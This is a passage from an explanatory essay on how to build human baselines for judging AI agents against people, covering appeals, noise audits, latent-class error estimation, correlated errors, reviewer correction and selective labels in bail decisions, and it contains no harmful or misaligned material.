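That is a sensible test for an employer deciding whether to rely on a model. But it sets a standard that employees may not always meet. The retailer still has no human baseline if it holds the agent to what a careful clerk would do but never checks how often its clerks meet that standard.

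### Appeals and other checks

A clerk's decision isn't always final, because customers can appeal. Suppose the clerks get 800 of the 10,000 claims wrong, with 500 false approvals and 300 false denials. Of the 300 customers they wrongly refused, 120 appeal and get their money. The appeals staff also wrongly pay 20 customers whom the clerks had rightly refused. That leaves 520 false approvals and 180 false denials, or 700 errors. The clerks' error rate is 8%, but the refund desk's error rate after appeals is 7%.

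Now suppose the agent makes 750 errors, with 650 false approvals and 100 false denials. If the customers it refuses appeal and win at the same rates, appeals will correct 40 of its false denials and add about 16 false approvals.

| | False approvals | False denials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 500 | 300 | 8.0% |
| Clerks with appeals | 520 | 180 | 7.0% |
| Agent alone | 650 | 100 | 7.5% |
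| Agent with appeals | 666 | 60 | 7.3% |

The agent does better than the clerks before appeals but worse after them, because appeals correct only false denials and the clerks make more of those. A retailer that plans to keep its appeals process should compare the two rows that include appeals. A retailer that plans to drop appeals when it adopts the agent should compare the agent alone (7.5%) with the clerks and appeals together (7.0%).

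The table leaves out the time and effort that customers spend on winning an appeal. It also assumes that people appeal against an agent's decisions as often as a clerk's, which the retailer would have to check. An appeal is also not always a second attempt at the same judgement. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that many offices give reasons for a first decision only if someone challenges it.

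The baseline should also include checks made before payment. If a supervisor reads every claim above £500, the retailer should compare the agent's decisions on those claims with the decisions made after the supervisor's check. It needs to find out whether its records hold those decisions or the clerk's first ones.

### Performance in a test and at work

The retailer could measure its clerks' error rate by giving them 200 claims whose right answers it already knows, but clerks may perform differently in a test than at work. At work, a clerk may have three minutes per claim and an angry customer on the phone. Working in quiet and knowing that someone will mark the answers should raise the clerk's score. But the clerk may be unable to look up the customer's history or ask a colleague during the test, which should lower it. The retailer can't predict which effect will be larger.

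The same concern applies in Utah. The physicians who check Doctronic's renewals know that the state receives the results, so they may read more carefully than a clinician clearing a queue of requests.

Published comparisons often omit the information readers need to judge such effects. Cowley and colleagues discuss a Stanford report which stated that language models had beaten people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. The papers behind the human scores left out important details, such as how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. Another study in the same report claimed that an image classifier had exceeded human performance, but the human score came from a single annotator.

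People can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as tiredness, forgotten instructions or a blurry image on a small screen. Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and the algorithm the same cases, or closely matched ones, and piloting the test to check that participants understand it. They also suggest shuffling the cases, adding some easy ones to catch people who aren't paying attention, and reporting how much scores vary. Members of the research team should not take part.

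Whether to prevent fatigue depends on the purpose of the comparison, as Cowley and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher who wants to know whether people or algorithms are better at recognising objects should try to prevent it. The retailer is choosing between an agent and clerks who get tired, so its measurement of the clerks' performance should include the effects of fatigue.

The retailer may learn most by taking both measurements. If its clerks get 3% of claims wrong in a quiet room and 8% wrong at their desks, giving them more time might remove more errors than installing the agent would.

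### Human comparison groups in AI evaluations

AI developers also need human baselines, for example when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should publish about such tests. If people took the test too, the developer should report how many took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should give their scores with a measure of uncertainty and explain any important difference between their test and the model's. It should also report how much time they had, which tools they could use and their incentive to do well. A developer with no human comparison group should explain why and offer some other point of comparison.

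The standard calls for details of experts' fields and experience because the word "expert" could cover people who know little about the threat. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that poorly motivated participants will set the baseline too low. In a weapons test, a low baseline makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may be too cautious. At the refund desk, it would make the agent look better than it is, and the retailer might hand over decisions to it too early.

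*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. All three reports included a version of a test on solving problems in virology experiments, but the Gemini report left out the human scores. It compared the model with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how the model compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

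Even then, the virology comparison was uneven, because the experts had to find every correct answer to a question while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer, but 44% and 35%, respectively, when they had to find them all. The review covers only three reports, on models that their developers have since replaced. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

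### Finished work as the yardstick

Much of the work that agents might take over isn't a yes-or-no decision. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, along with the work a professional produced for each. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

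The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had the top score, 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The index still depends on human evaluators because AI judges scored the new models far too generously, with a figure for GPT-5.5 that was almost three times too high.

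The professionals have no error rate in this index, because their work is the standard. They were experienced, averaging 2,341 hours on the freelance platform Upwork. Most projects are samples of past work that freelancers sold to the researchers, and a freelancer has good reason to pick samples that went well. The automation rate therefore measures how often an agent matches a professional's successful work, not how often it would match whoever a client happened to hire. To find that out, someone would have to give each brief to a second freelancer and grade the result the same way.

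Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) did measure people in this way in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They hired 48 workers, three for each of 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, and ran four agents on the same tasks. Automated checks scored both groups' work at several stages, so the people could fail too. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time.

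Those agents ran on models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap may be much smaller today. The human baseline is also limited. It had only three workers per task, and the researchers chose them for their portfolios and client ratings and recorded their screens. An average freelancer working unobserved might well have done worse.

### Human records that are partly AI

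Wang and colleagues let the workers use any tools they liked, and 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI. Of the workers who used AI, three quarters wanted help with particular steps and the rest relied on it for whole tasks.

The retailer's records may contain the same mixture. When Gallup first asked American workers in 2023, 21% said they used AI at work at least occasionally (The Independent, *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*). By February 2026 the figure was 50%, and 13% used it every day (TechRadar, *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*). Frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, according to an article on Gallup's November findings (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). These figures don't show how many people let AI influence their decisions, because a clerk who uses a chatbot only to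 polish an email counts as a user just like one who asks it whether to pay a claim.

Even a modest amount of such help could distort the shadow run. Suppose that on 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, the clerks asked a chatbot built on the same model as the agent and did what it suggested. If the agent gives the same answers as the chatbot, it will agree with the clerks on all 2,000, including any the chatbot got wrong. It then needs to agree with them on only 90% of the other 8,000 to reach the overall rate of 92%.

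The retailer should keep these claims in the baseline if it wants to know whether the agent would improve on the present refund desk, because the agent would replace clerks who use chatbots. To learn how well the clerks decide by themselves, it needs claims from before they had such tools, though its policy or customers may have changed since then. A new test would let the retailer control which tools the clerks use. For example, the experts in a sample report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate their standard may use the internet but not AI assistants. For past claims, the retailer can check its software logs and ask the clerks whether they used chatbots. They are more likely to answer honestly if they don't expect to be punished.

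## What disagreement among people reveals about their accuracy

A retailer that has no record of the correct decisions can learn something about its clerks by giving the same claims to more than one of them. Suppose it has a second clerk decide each of 500 past claims without seeing the first decision. At ten minutes a claim, this takes about 83 hours. Suppose also that the two decisions match on 87% of the claims.

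When the two clerks disagree, as they do on the other 13%, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least 6.5%, a minimum that can be calculated without knowing which clerk was right. With a sample of 500, chance could move the 87% agreement rate by about three points either way, so the true minimum might be as low as 5%. That is still above 4%, the rate the clerks' errors must exceed for the agent to be more accurate. The agent may therefore be better, but the retailer still doesn't know how far the clerks' error rate is above the minimum.

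### Bias and noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide error into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Suppose the right refund is £100, and five clerks offer £80, £90, £110, £120 and £150. Their average offer is £110, so the bias is £10. The noise is the standard deviation of the offers, about £24.50.

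Statisticians often measure total error by squaring each error and taking the average, which gives the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For the five clerks, the total error of 700 is made up of 100 from bias and 600 from noise. The retailer can calculate the noise from the offers alone, but it needs to know that the right refund was £100 to calculate the bias. The equation also means that removing noise reduces the total error by the same amount whatever the bias is.

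The same equation works for yes-or-no decisions if an approval counts as 1 and a denial as 0. Suppose the retailer should pay a claim, and 30% of its clerks would deny it. The error rate of 0.30 is the sum of 0.09 from bias (0.3²) and 0.21 from noise (0.3 × 0.7). Two clerks picked at random would disagree 42% of the time, which is twice the noise. Since the error rate can't be lower than the noise, a 13% disagreement rate implies an error rate of at least 6.5%.

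### The noise audit

A noise audit measures this variation by having many people judge the same cases independently. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes one he ran at an insurance company. About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, priced realistic cases of insuring financial firms against fraud. To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $14,500 and $25,500 differ by $11,000, which is 55% of their $20,000 average.

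The median difference between underwriters was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. In an interview for Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman says the insurance company's executives had expected about 10%. He and his colleagues also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, and the median answer was again 10%.

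The executives' guess was probably so low because an insurer seldom prices the same case twice, so the differences never show up in its records. The refund desk's records have the same gap, since each claim normally goes to one clerk. Large differences also occur in more formal settings. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

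In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony distinguishes this "system noise" between people from noise within one person, who may answer the same problem differently the second time. The two-clerk comparison measures both kinds together. To separate them, the retailer would also need to have some clerks decide their own old claims again.

Unclear rules cause some of the disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three PhD students classify political texts using written instructions. On one task, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A retailer could make its clerks more consistent in the same way, but they would become more accurate only if the clearer rule was the right one.

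### Errors that everyone shares

The clerks who misunderstood the rule on opened goods wrongly denied 70% of those claims. A noise audit of these clerks would find plenty of disagreement. If a supervisor with the same misunderstanding trained them to deny every such claim, the disagreement would disappear, but their error rate on these claims would rise from 70% to 100%.

No analysis of the clerks' decisions alone can detect this. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes the same limitation in panels of AI judges. Vote entropy, a common measure of a panel's disagreement, is zero whether the judges are all right or all wrong.

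A noise audit gives a minimum error rate. An insurer whose underwriters differ by 55% when pricing the same case knows that many of its premiums are wrong. A difference of 2% would show that the underwriters were consistent, but not that their premiums were right.

### An upper limit on human accuracy

Xu and colleagues use agreement between people to set an upper limit on their average accuracy. They assume that if one person is right about a case, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it. This is plausible because some cases are easier than others. In their test with generated images, an annotator named the most common shape correctly 54.2% of the time overall, and 58.6% of the time when another annotator also got it right.

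For two equally accurate clerks, the argument takes three steps:

1. The clerks agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right.
2. If each is right with probability p, the assumption makes the probability that both are right at least p × p.
3. So p² is at most 0.87, and p is at most √0.87, or 93.3%.

Halving the disagreement rate gave a limit of 93.5% without any assumption, so the assumption lowers the limit very little here. The reduction is larger when people agree less. At 50% agreement, halving gives a limit of 75% and the square root gives 70.7%.

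With more than two people, the limit is the square root of the average agreement across all pairs. The version that Xu and colleagues prove also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit to 96.7% for the two clerks. The gap between the two versions shrinks as more people take part.

Neither version gives a lower limit on the clerks' accuracy, because two clerks who share a misunderstanding could agree on 87% of claims and be right on far fewer than 93.3%.

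### Certifying that a model beats people

Xu and colleagues combine this upper limit on human accuracy with their lower limit on a model's accuracy. The lower limit is the rate at which the model agrees with people, and it holds as long as the model corrects more of their mistakes than it repeats. If the assumptions hold and the agreement rate is higher than the upper limit on human accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average person.

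The refund agent fails this test because its 92% agreement is below the clerks' limit of 93.3%. That doesn't show it is worse than the clerks, since avoiding their mistakes also lowers its agreement rate.

Comparing a model with the majority vote of several people makes the test easier to pass, because a majority usually makes fewer mistakes than one person. On the generated images, the stronger of two models passed only with more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

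Xu and colleagues also applied the test to published results on language tasks. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the stricter limit on average human accuracy was 90.4%. A model called SemBERT agreed with the human majority on 91.9% of 10,000 items, so the test certified it as better than the average human with 99.99% confidence. On a sentiment task with only 1,821 items, another model exceeded the stricter limit by a similar margin, 97.1% to 96.0%, but the confidence was just 62%. On a version with five degrees of sentiment, no model came close to passing.

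The test can identify the wrong party as more accurate if the agent has learned the clerks' mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are for opened goods and should all be approved, but each clerk denies 70% of them, independently of the others. The clerks decide every other claim correctly, so each is right on 93% of all claims. An agent that learns from their decisions denies every claim for opened goods and decides the rest correctly, so it is right on 90%.

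Any two of these clerks agree on 95.8% of claims, so their accuracy is at most 97.9%. The majority of five clerks is wrong on about 84% of the opened goods, so the agent agrees with the majority on 98.4% of all claims. The agent therefore passes the test as better than the average clerk, although it makes 300 more mistakes. The lower bound fails because the agent gives the same answer as the majority whenever the majority is wrong. Adding more clerks would make the result more misleading, because the majority of a larger group would deny opened goods even more consistently and the agent's score would approach 100%.

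### Solving for the error rates

Latent-class estimation is meant to give actual error rates rather than limits on them. It treats the right answer as a hidden ("latent") category and estimates the error rates that best explain who agreed with whom. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for estimating patients' true responses from the answers clinicians recorded.

The refund example shows how it works. Suppose the two clerks agree on 87% of claims and the agent agrees with each of them on 92%. Assume that all three make their errors independently, and that each is as likely to be wrong on a good claim as on a bad one. If two parties are right with probabilities p and q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is

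A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which can be rewritten as

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For the two clerks, the left side is 0.74. If they are equally accurate, 2p − 1 is √0.74, or 0.86, and each clerk is right on 93.0% of claims. For the agent and either clerk, the left side is 0.84. Dividing by 0.86 gives about 0.976 for the agent's 2p − 1, so the agent is right on 98.8% of claims. On these assumptions, the retailer can work out without checking any claims that the agent makes about a sixth as many mistakes as a clerk.

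The equations have a second solution in which everyone is nearly always wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which studies repeated yes-or-no judgements, rules out this solution by requiring the false-positive and false-negative rates to add up to less than 100%. It also proves that its model needs at least three independent judgements per case.

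The full method allows each party to have its own rates of false approvals and false denials. With three parties, there are six error rates to estimate, and the share of claims that deserve payment is a seventh unknown. The data are the shares of claims with each pattern of decisions, such as approve, approve, deny. There are eight patterns, but their shares add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers for estimating the seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene's procedure can start from the majority's answers, use them to estimate each party's error rates, re-estimate the correct answers with more weight on the parties that seem more reliable, and repeat until the results settle.

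Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests are enough to estimate each test's error rates if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. The retailer could try this with one clerk and the agent by separating new customers from returning ones. It would have to assume that the clerk's error rates are the same for both groups, and that the agent's are too. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) explains that, for yes-or-no decisions, the underlying model is the same as Dawid and Skene's.

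*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the method's key assumption as independence between the parties' answers once the right answer is fixed. This means that one clerk's mistake on a claim must not make another clerk's mistake on it more likely. If the clerks and the agent share errors, the method can overestimate their accuracy.

The retailer's refund records would look the same whether the agent was right on 98.8% of claims or made more errors than either clerk. The clerks split on 13% of claims, and on each of these the agent has to side with one of them. To agree with each clerk on 92% of claims, it must also contradict both on 1.5%. If it sided with the wrong clerk every time and was wrong whenever it contradicted both, its error rate would be 14.5% and each clerk's would be 6.5%, plus any claims that all three got wrong.

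With three parties, the full method uses all seven numbers to find the seven unknowns, so none are left to test the assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption for panels of language models, because the models share training data and methods. Without it, the method can give only upper and lower limits on the error rates.

### How independent errors are in practice

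AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

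Newer models also tend to be wrong on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that, on one dataset, when at least one of two models misclassified a document, both did so 52% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

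Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on one dataset, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on this dataset, lower than a simple majority vote at 72.0%, although it did slightly better than the majority on another. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that often divided them, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

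By the same measure, Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges. The errors of several clerks are therefore probably closer to independent than those of several AI models, but they aren't independent either.

The retailer also needs to know how far an agent's errors overlap with those of people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models. Suppose a clerk and an agent are each wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of claims. At a correlation of 0.41, both are wrong on 4.7%. The agent is then right on 53% of the clerk's errors, so the assumption behind the lower bound of Xu and colleagues only just holds. At a correlation of 0.60, the agent is right on 36% of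 the clerk's errors and the assumption fails.

Shi and colleagues also found that people's errors overlapped more with the model's when they had AI assistance, as clerks who use chatbots do.

Part of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for everyone. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models on texts from 14 political science studies. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, the models matched one person on 89% of the texts where two others agreed, and on 66% of the texts where those two disagreed. These figures show that people and models have trouble with the same texts, but not that they reach the same wrong answers.

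Forecasting studies report some of the highest correlations. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the correlation between the forecasting errors of people and GPT-5 models was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 among three older models. The high figures are partly due to chance, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who gave it sensible odds is wrong in the same direction.

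Spiro also compared the topics on which models and people tended to overestimate the chance of an event. Before ChatGPT's release, the people's pattern already resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the models learned it from human writing. But that comparison covers only five topics.

People and AI models don't always make the same errors. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of fine-tuned models and a majority of experts judged 89 research pitches. The models were wrong on 33 and the experts on 52. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the errors of people and AI hardly overlapped on one dataset, Hidden Agenda.

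Because these results vary so much, the retailer can't use a correlation from another task. It has to measure the overlap on refund claims whose right answers it knows.

### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Known answers also let the retailer correct for its reviewers' mistakes, by solving the earlier formula for the agent's accuracy. If reviewers pass a share s of right decisions (their sensitivity), f of wrong ones (their false-positive rate) and q of all the agent's decisions, then

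accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* traces this approach to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. If reviewers pass 95% of right decisions, 30% of wrong ones and 90% of the agent's decisions overall, the agent's accuracy is (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 92.3%. If they passed 75% of wrong decisions instead, and still 90% overall, the agent's accuracy would be 75%.

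If the same reviewers pass 87% of the clerks' decisions, the same correction puts the clerks' accuracy at 87.7%. The agent then leads by 4.6 points in accuracy but only three in pass rate, because reviewers who pass some wrong decisions and reject some right ones make the two look more alike. This assumes that the reviewers are equally strict with both, which they may not be if they can tell which decisions came from colleagues.

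The result is only as precise as the estimates of s and f. Suppose the retailer measures them on 200 right decisions and 50 wrong ones, and the reviewers then check 1,000 of the agent's decisions. The margin of error on the 92.3% would be about 5.4 points. Checking 10,000 decisions would reduce it only to about 4.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 250 known cases.

The estimate is also less precise when reviewers are poor at telling right decisions from wrong ones, because s − f is then small and dividing by it magnifies any error. For the reviewers who pass 75% of wrong decisions, changing the sensitivity, s, from 95% to 93% would raise the agent's estimated accuracy from 75% to 83%.

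AI reviewers often have this weakness. On questions with images, GPT-5.5 passed 84.4% of right answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* examined 56 pairings of an AI reviewer with another model on a set of text questions. Even under ideal conditions, only six pairings would have needed fewer human checks than having people check a random sample of the model's answers.

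The known cases must also resemble the decisions under review. Suppose the retailer measures its reviewers on clerks' wrong decisions and finds they pass 30%. If the agent gives more persuasive reasons for its mistakes, the reviewers might pass 60% of those. The agent's accuracy would then be 85.7% instead of 92.3%, putting it below the clerks' 87.7%. Measuring the reviewers separately on the agent's decisions and on the clerks' would avoid this error.

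## When past decisions hid the outcome

Later facts can supply the known answers that these corrections need. But in many kinds of work, those facts emerge only after one of the two possible decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this difficulty. A "label" is the outcome that would show whether a decision was right.

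### The hidden half of the errors

A judge at a bail hearing can release someone who goes on to offend, or detain someone who would have behaved.

| | Would behave if released | Would offend if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | Right decision, visible | Wrongful release, visible |
| Judge detains | Wrongful detention, hidden | Right decision, hidden |

Police and court records show when a judge wrongly released someone, but they can't show when a judge wrongly detained someone, because nobody can observe how that person would have behaved if released. The records would therefore show no mistakes by a judge who detained everyone.

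D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to test a machine-learning system on its loan officers' past decisions. The repayment record showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there was no record when an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved. The company could therefore see whether the system would avoid bad loans, but not whether it would find good borrowers whom the officers had turned away.

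The retailer faces the same gap if it can check a claim only by inspecting the goods. Suppose all 10,000 claims are for faulty items. If the clerks approve a claim, the customer sends the item back and the warehouse examines it. Otherwise, the customer keeps it. If the agent would also approve 9,000 claims, the 800 disagreements split evenly into 400 claims that the clerks paid and the agent would refuse, and 400 that the clerks refused and the agent would pay.

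The warehouse can show who was right only on the claims that the clerks paid. Suppose it finds that the agent was right on 250 of those 400, so the agent made 100 fewer mistakes on them than the clerks did. The agent could be right on anywhere from none to all of the 400 claims that the clerks refused. Overall, the agent could make anywhere from 500 fewer mistakes than the clerks to 300 more.

The retailer could still ask some refused customers to send in their items. A lender can't recover missing outcomes this way, because a loan that nobody made has no repayment record. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) draws the same distinction between outcomes that exist but stay hidden and outcomes that never occur.

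### Filling in the missing outcomes

In lending, the cases with a known outcome are not typical, because loan officers have already rejected the applicants who looked risky to them. Testing the agent only on these cases is the easiest option, but it can mislead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

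Another response is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same age, charges and criminal record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains that this can fail because judges also see things the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If a judge detained someone because of a tattoo that does signal danger, the outcome borrowed from released people makes that person look too safe and the detention look like a mistake. If the judge was reacting to something irrelevant, such as a slouch, the borrowed outcome may be about right. The method therefore works only if the judge's extra information had no predictive value, which is part of what the comparison is supposed to find out.

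A third option is to trust people where they agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes for cases they decide consistently, when there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. That may help train an algorithm, but it cannot measure how often the experts are wrong. For example, if a supervisor had taught clerks to refuse every claim for opened goods, the clerks would get a perfect score on those claims even if some of the refusals were wrong.

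### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges, so it doesn't need to fill in missing outcomes.

Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. Judge Adams releases 900, of whom 180 fail, meaning they commit a crime or miss their court date. Judge Brown releases 700, of whom 120 fail. The court wants to know whether an algorithm that also released 700 would do better than Brown, so it has the algorithm score the risk of everyone Adams released.

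| Algorithm's risk score | Released by Adams | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 30 |
| Medium | 300 | 60 |
| High | 200 | 90 |
| Total | 900 | 180 |

The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Start with the 900 people whom Adams released, because the court knows what all of them did.
2. Let the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until only 700 remain, the number that Brown released. Here it detains the 200 people with high scores.
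3. Count the failures among the remaining 700, which come to 30 + 60 = 90.
4. Compare that with Brown's 120.

At the same release rate, the algorithm has 30 fewer failures per 1,000 defendants than Brown, so it must also have about 30 fewer wrongful detentions. Random assignment gives the two judges similar defendants, so roughly the same number in each group would behave if released. The algorithm releases 610 of those people and Brown releases 580, so Brown jails about 30 more of them.

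The method depends on the random assignment. If Adams handled mostly shoplifters and Brown mostly burglars, the comparison would be weak evidence about the algorithm. The method also cannot test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge did, and it uses only that judge's cases, which may be few.

A less obvious weakness is that the algorithm benefits from Adams's own screening. She detained 100 people, perhaps because of something she saw in court, and the comparison keeps them all detained. On its own, the algorithm might have released 40 of them and detained 40 more people with medium scores. Suppose 8 of those 40 people with medium scores failed. The algorithm would then have 82 failures if none of the 40 people it released from Adams's group failed, and 122 if all of them did. At 122, it would be slightly worse than Brown.

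The judges must also be trying to prevent the same failures that the researchers count. When judges have other aims, the comparison has what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call an "omitted payoff" problem. A judge passing sentence, for instance, may jail someone as punishment rather than because of a prediction. They describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that reduced this problem by using bail decisions, where the law told judges to consider only the risks of flight and rearrest. The study also used differences in leniency between judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, it tried a range of assumptions about what those defendants would have done if released. Its simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

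### Estimating the errors nobody saw

Contraction compares an algorithm with a judge but does not give an error rate for either. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls it a heuristic and treats the assignment of judges as an "instrumental variable", which is something that changes a person's chance of release without affecting how they would behave once released.

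One way to use such a variable is to extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone, because that judge's failure rate would be the rate for all defendants. Of the people Brown released, 17.1% failed, and of those Adams released, 20% failed. If the failure rate keeps rising in a straight line as judges release more people, it reaches about 21.4%, or 214 failures per 1,000, when everyone is released.

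The other 786 would behave if released. Brown released 580 people who behaved, so about 206 of the 300 people he detained didn't need to be in jail. Adding his 120 wrongful releases gives an error rate of about 33%, and most of those errors don't appear in the court's records. But the estimate depends on a straight line drawn through two points. If the true failure rate were 25%, Brown's wrongful detentions would fall to 170 and his error rate to 29%. A court with dozens of judges, some of whom release nearly everyone, could make a much better estimate.

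### The Dane County trial

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) improves judges' decisions at first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, a judge decides whether to give an arrested person a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which does. The researchers used random assignment to create a fair comparison, instead of relying on differences between judges.

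The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The tool is much simpler than a modern AI system. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its weights seem to come from a standard statistical model, rounded to whole numbers.

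The researchers chose at random which cases came with the PSA's advice, and the judge always made the decision. Their analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation:

| | Judge without advice (943 cases) | Judge with advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
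| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Only the tool chose cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Without the tool's advice, the judge and the tool disagreed in 30.1% of cases, and the tool was harsher in about two thirds of those. With the advice, they disagreed in 24.5%. The judge evidently paid some attention to the tool, but the table does not show whether that improved the decisions.

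The researchers counted two kinds of error. The first, which is visible, is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. The second, which can't be observed, is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond.

### Why the trial can measure a difference but not an error rate

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the hidden errors without seeing them. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, assigned at random:

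| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 180 | 160 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 570 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

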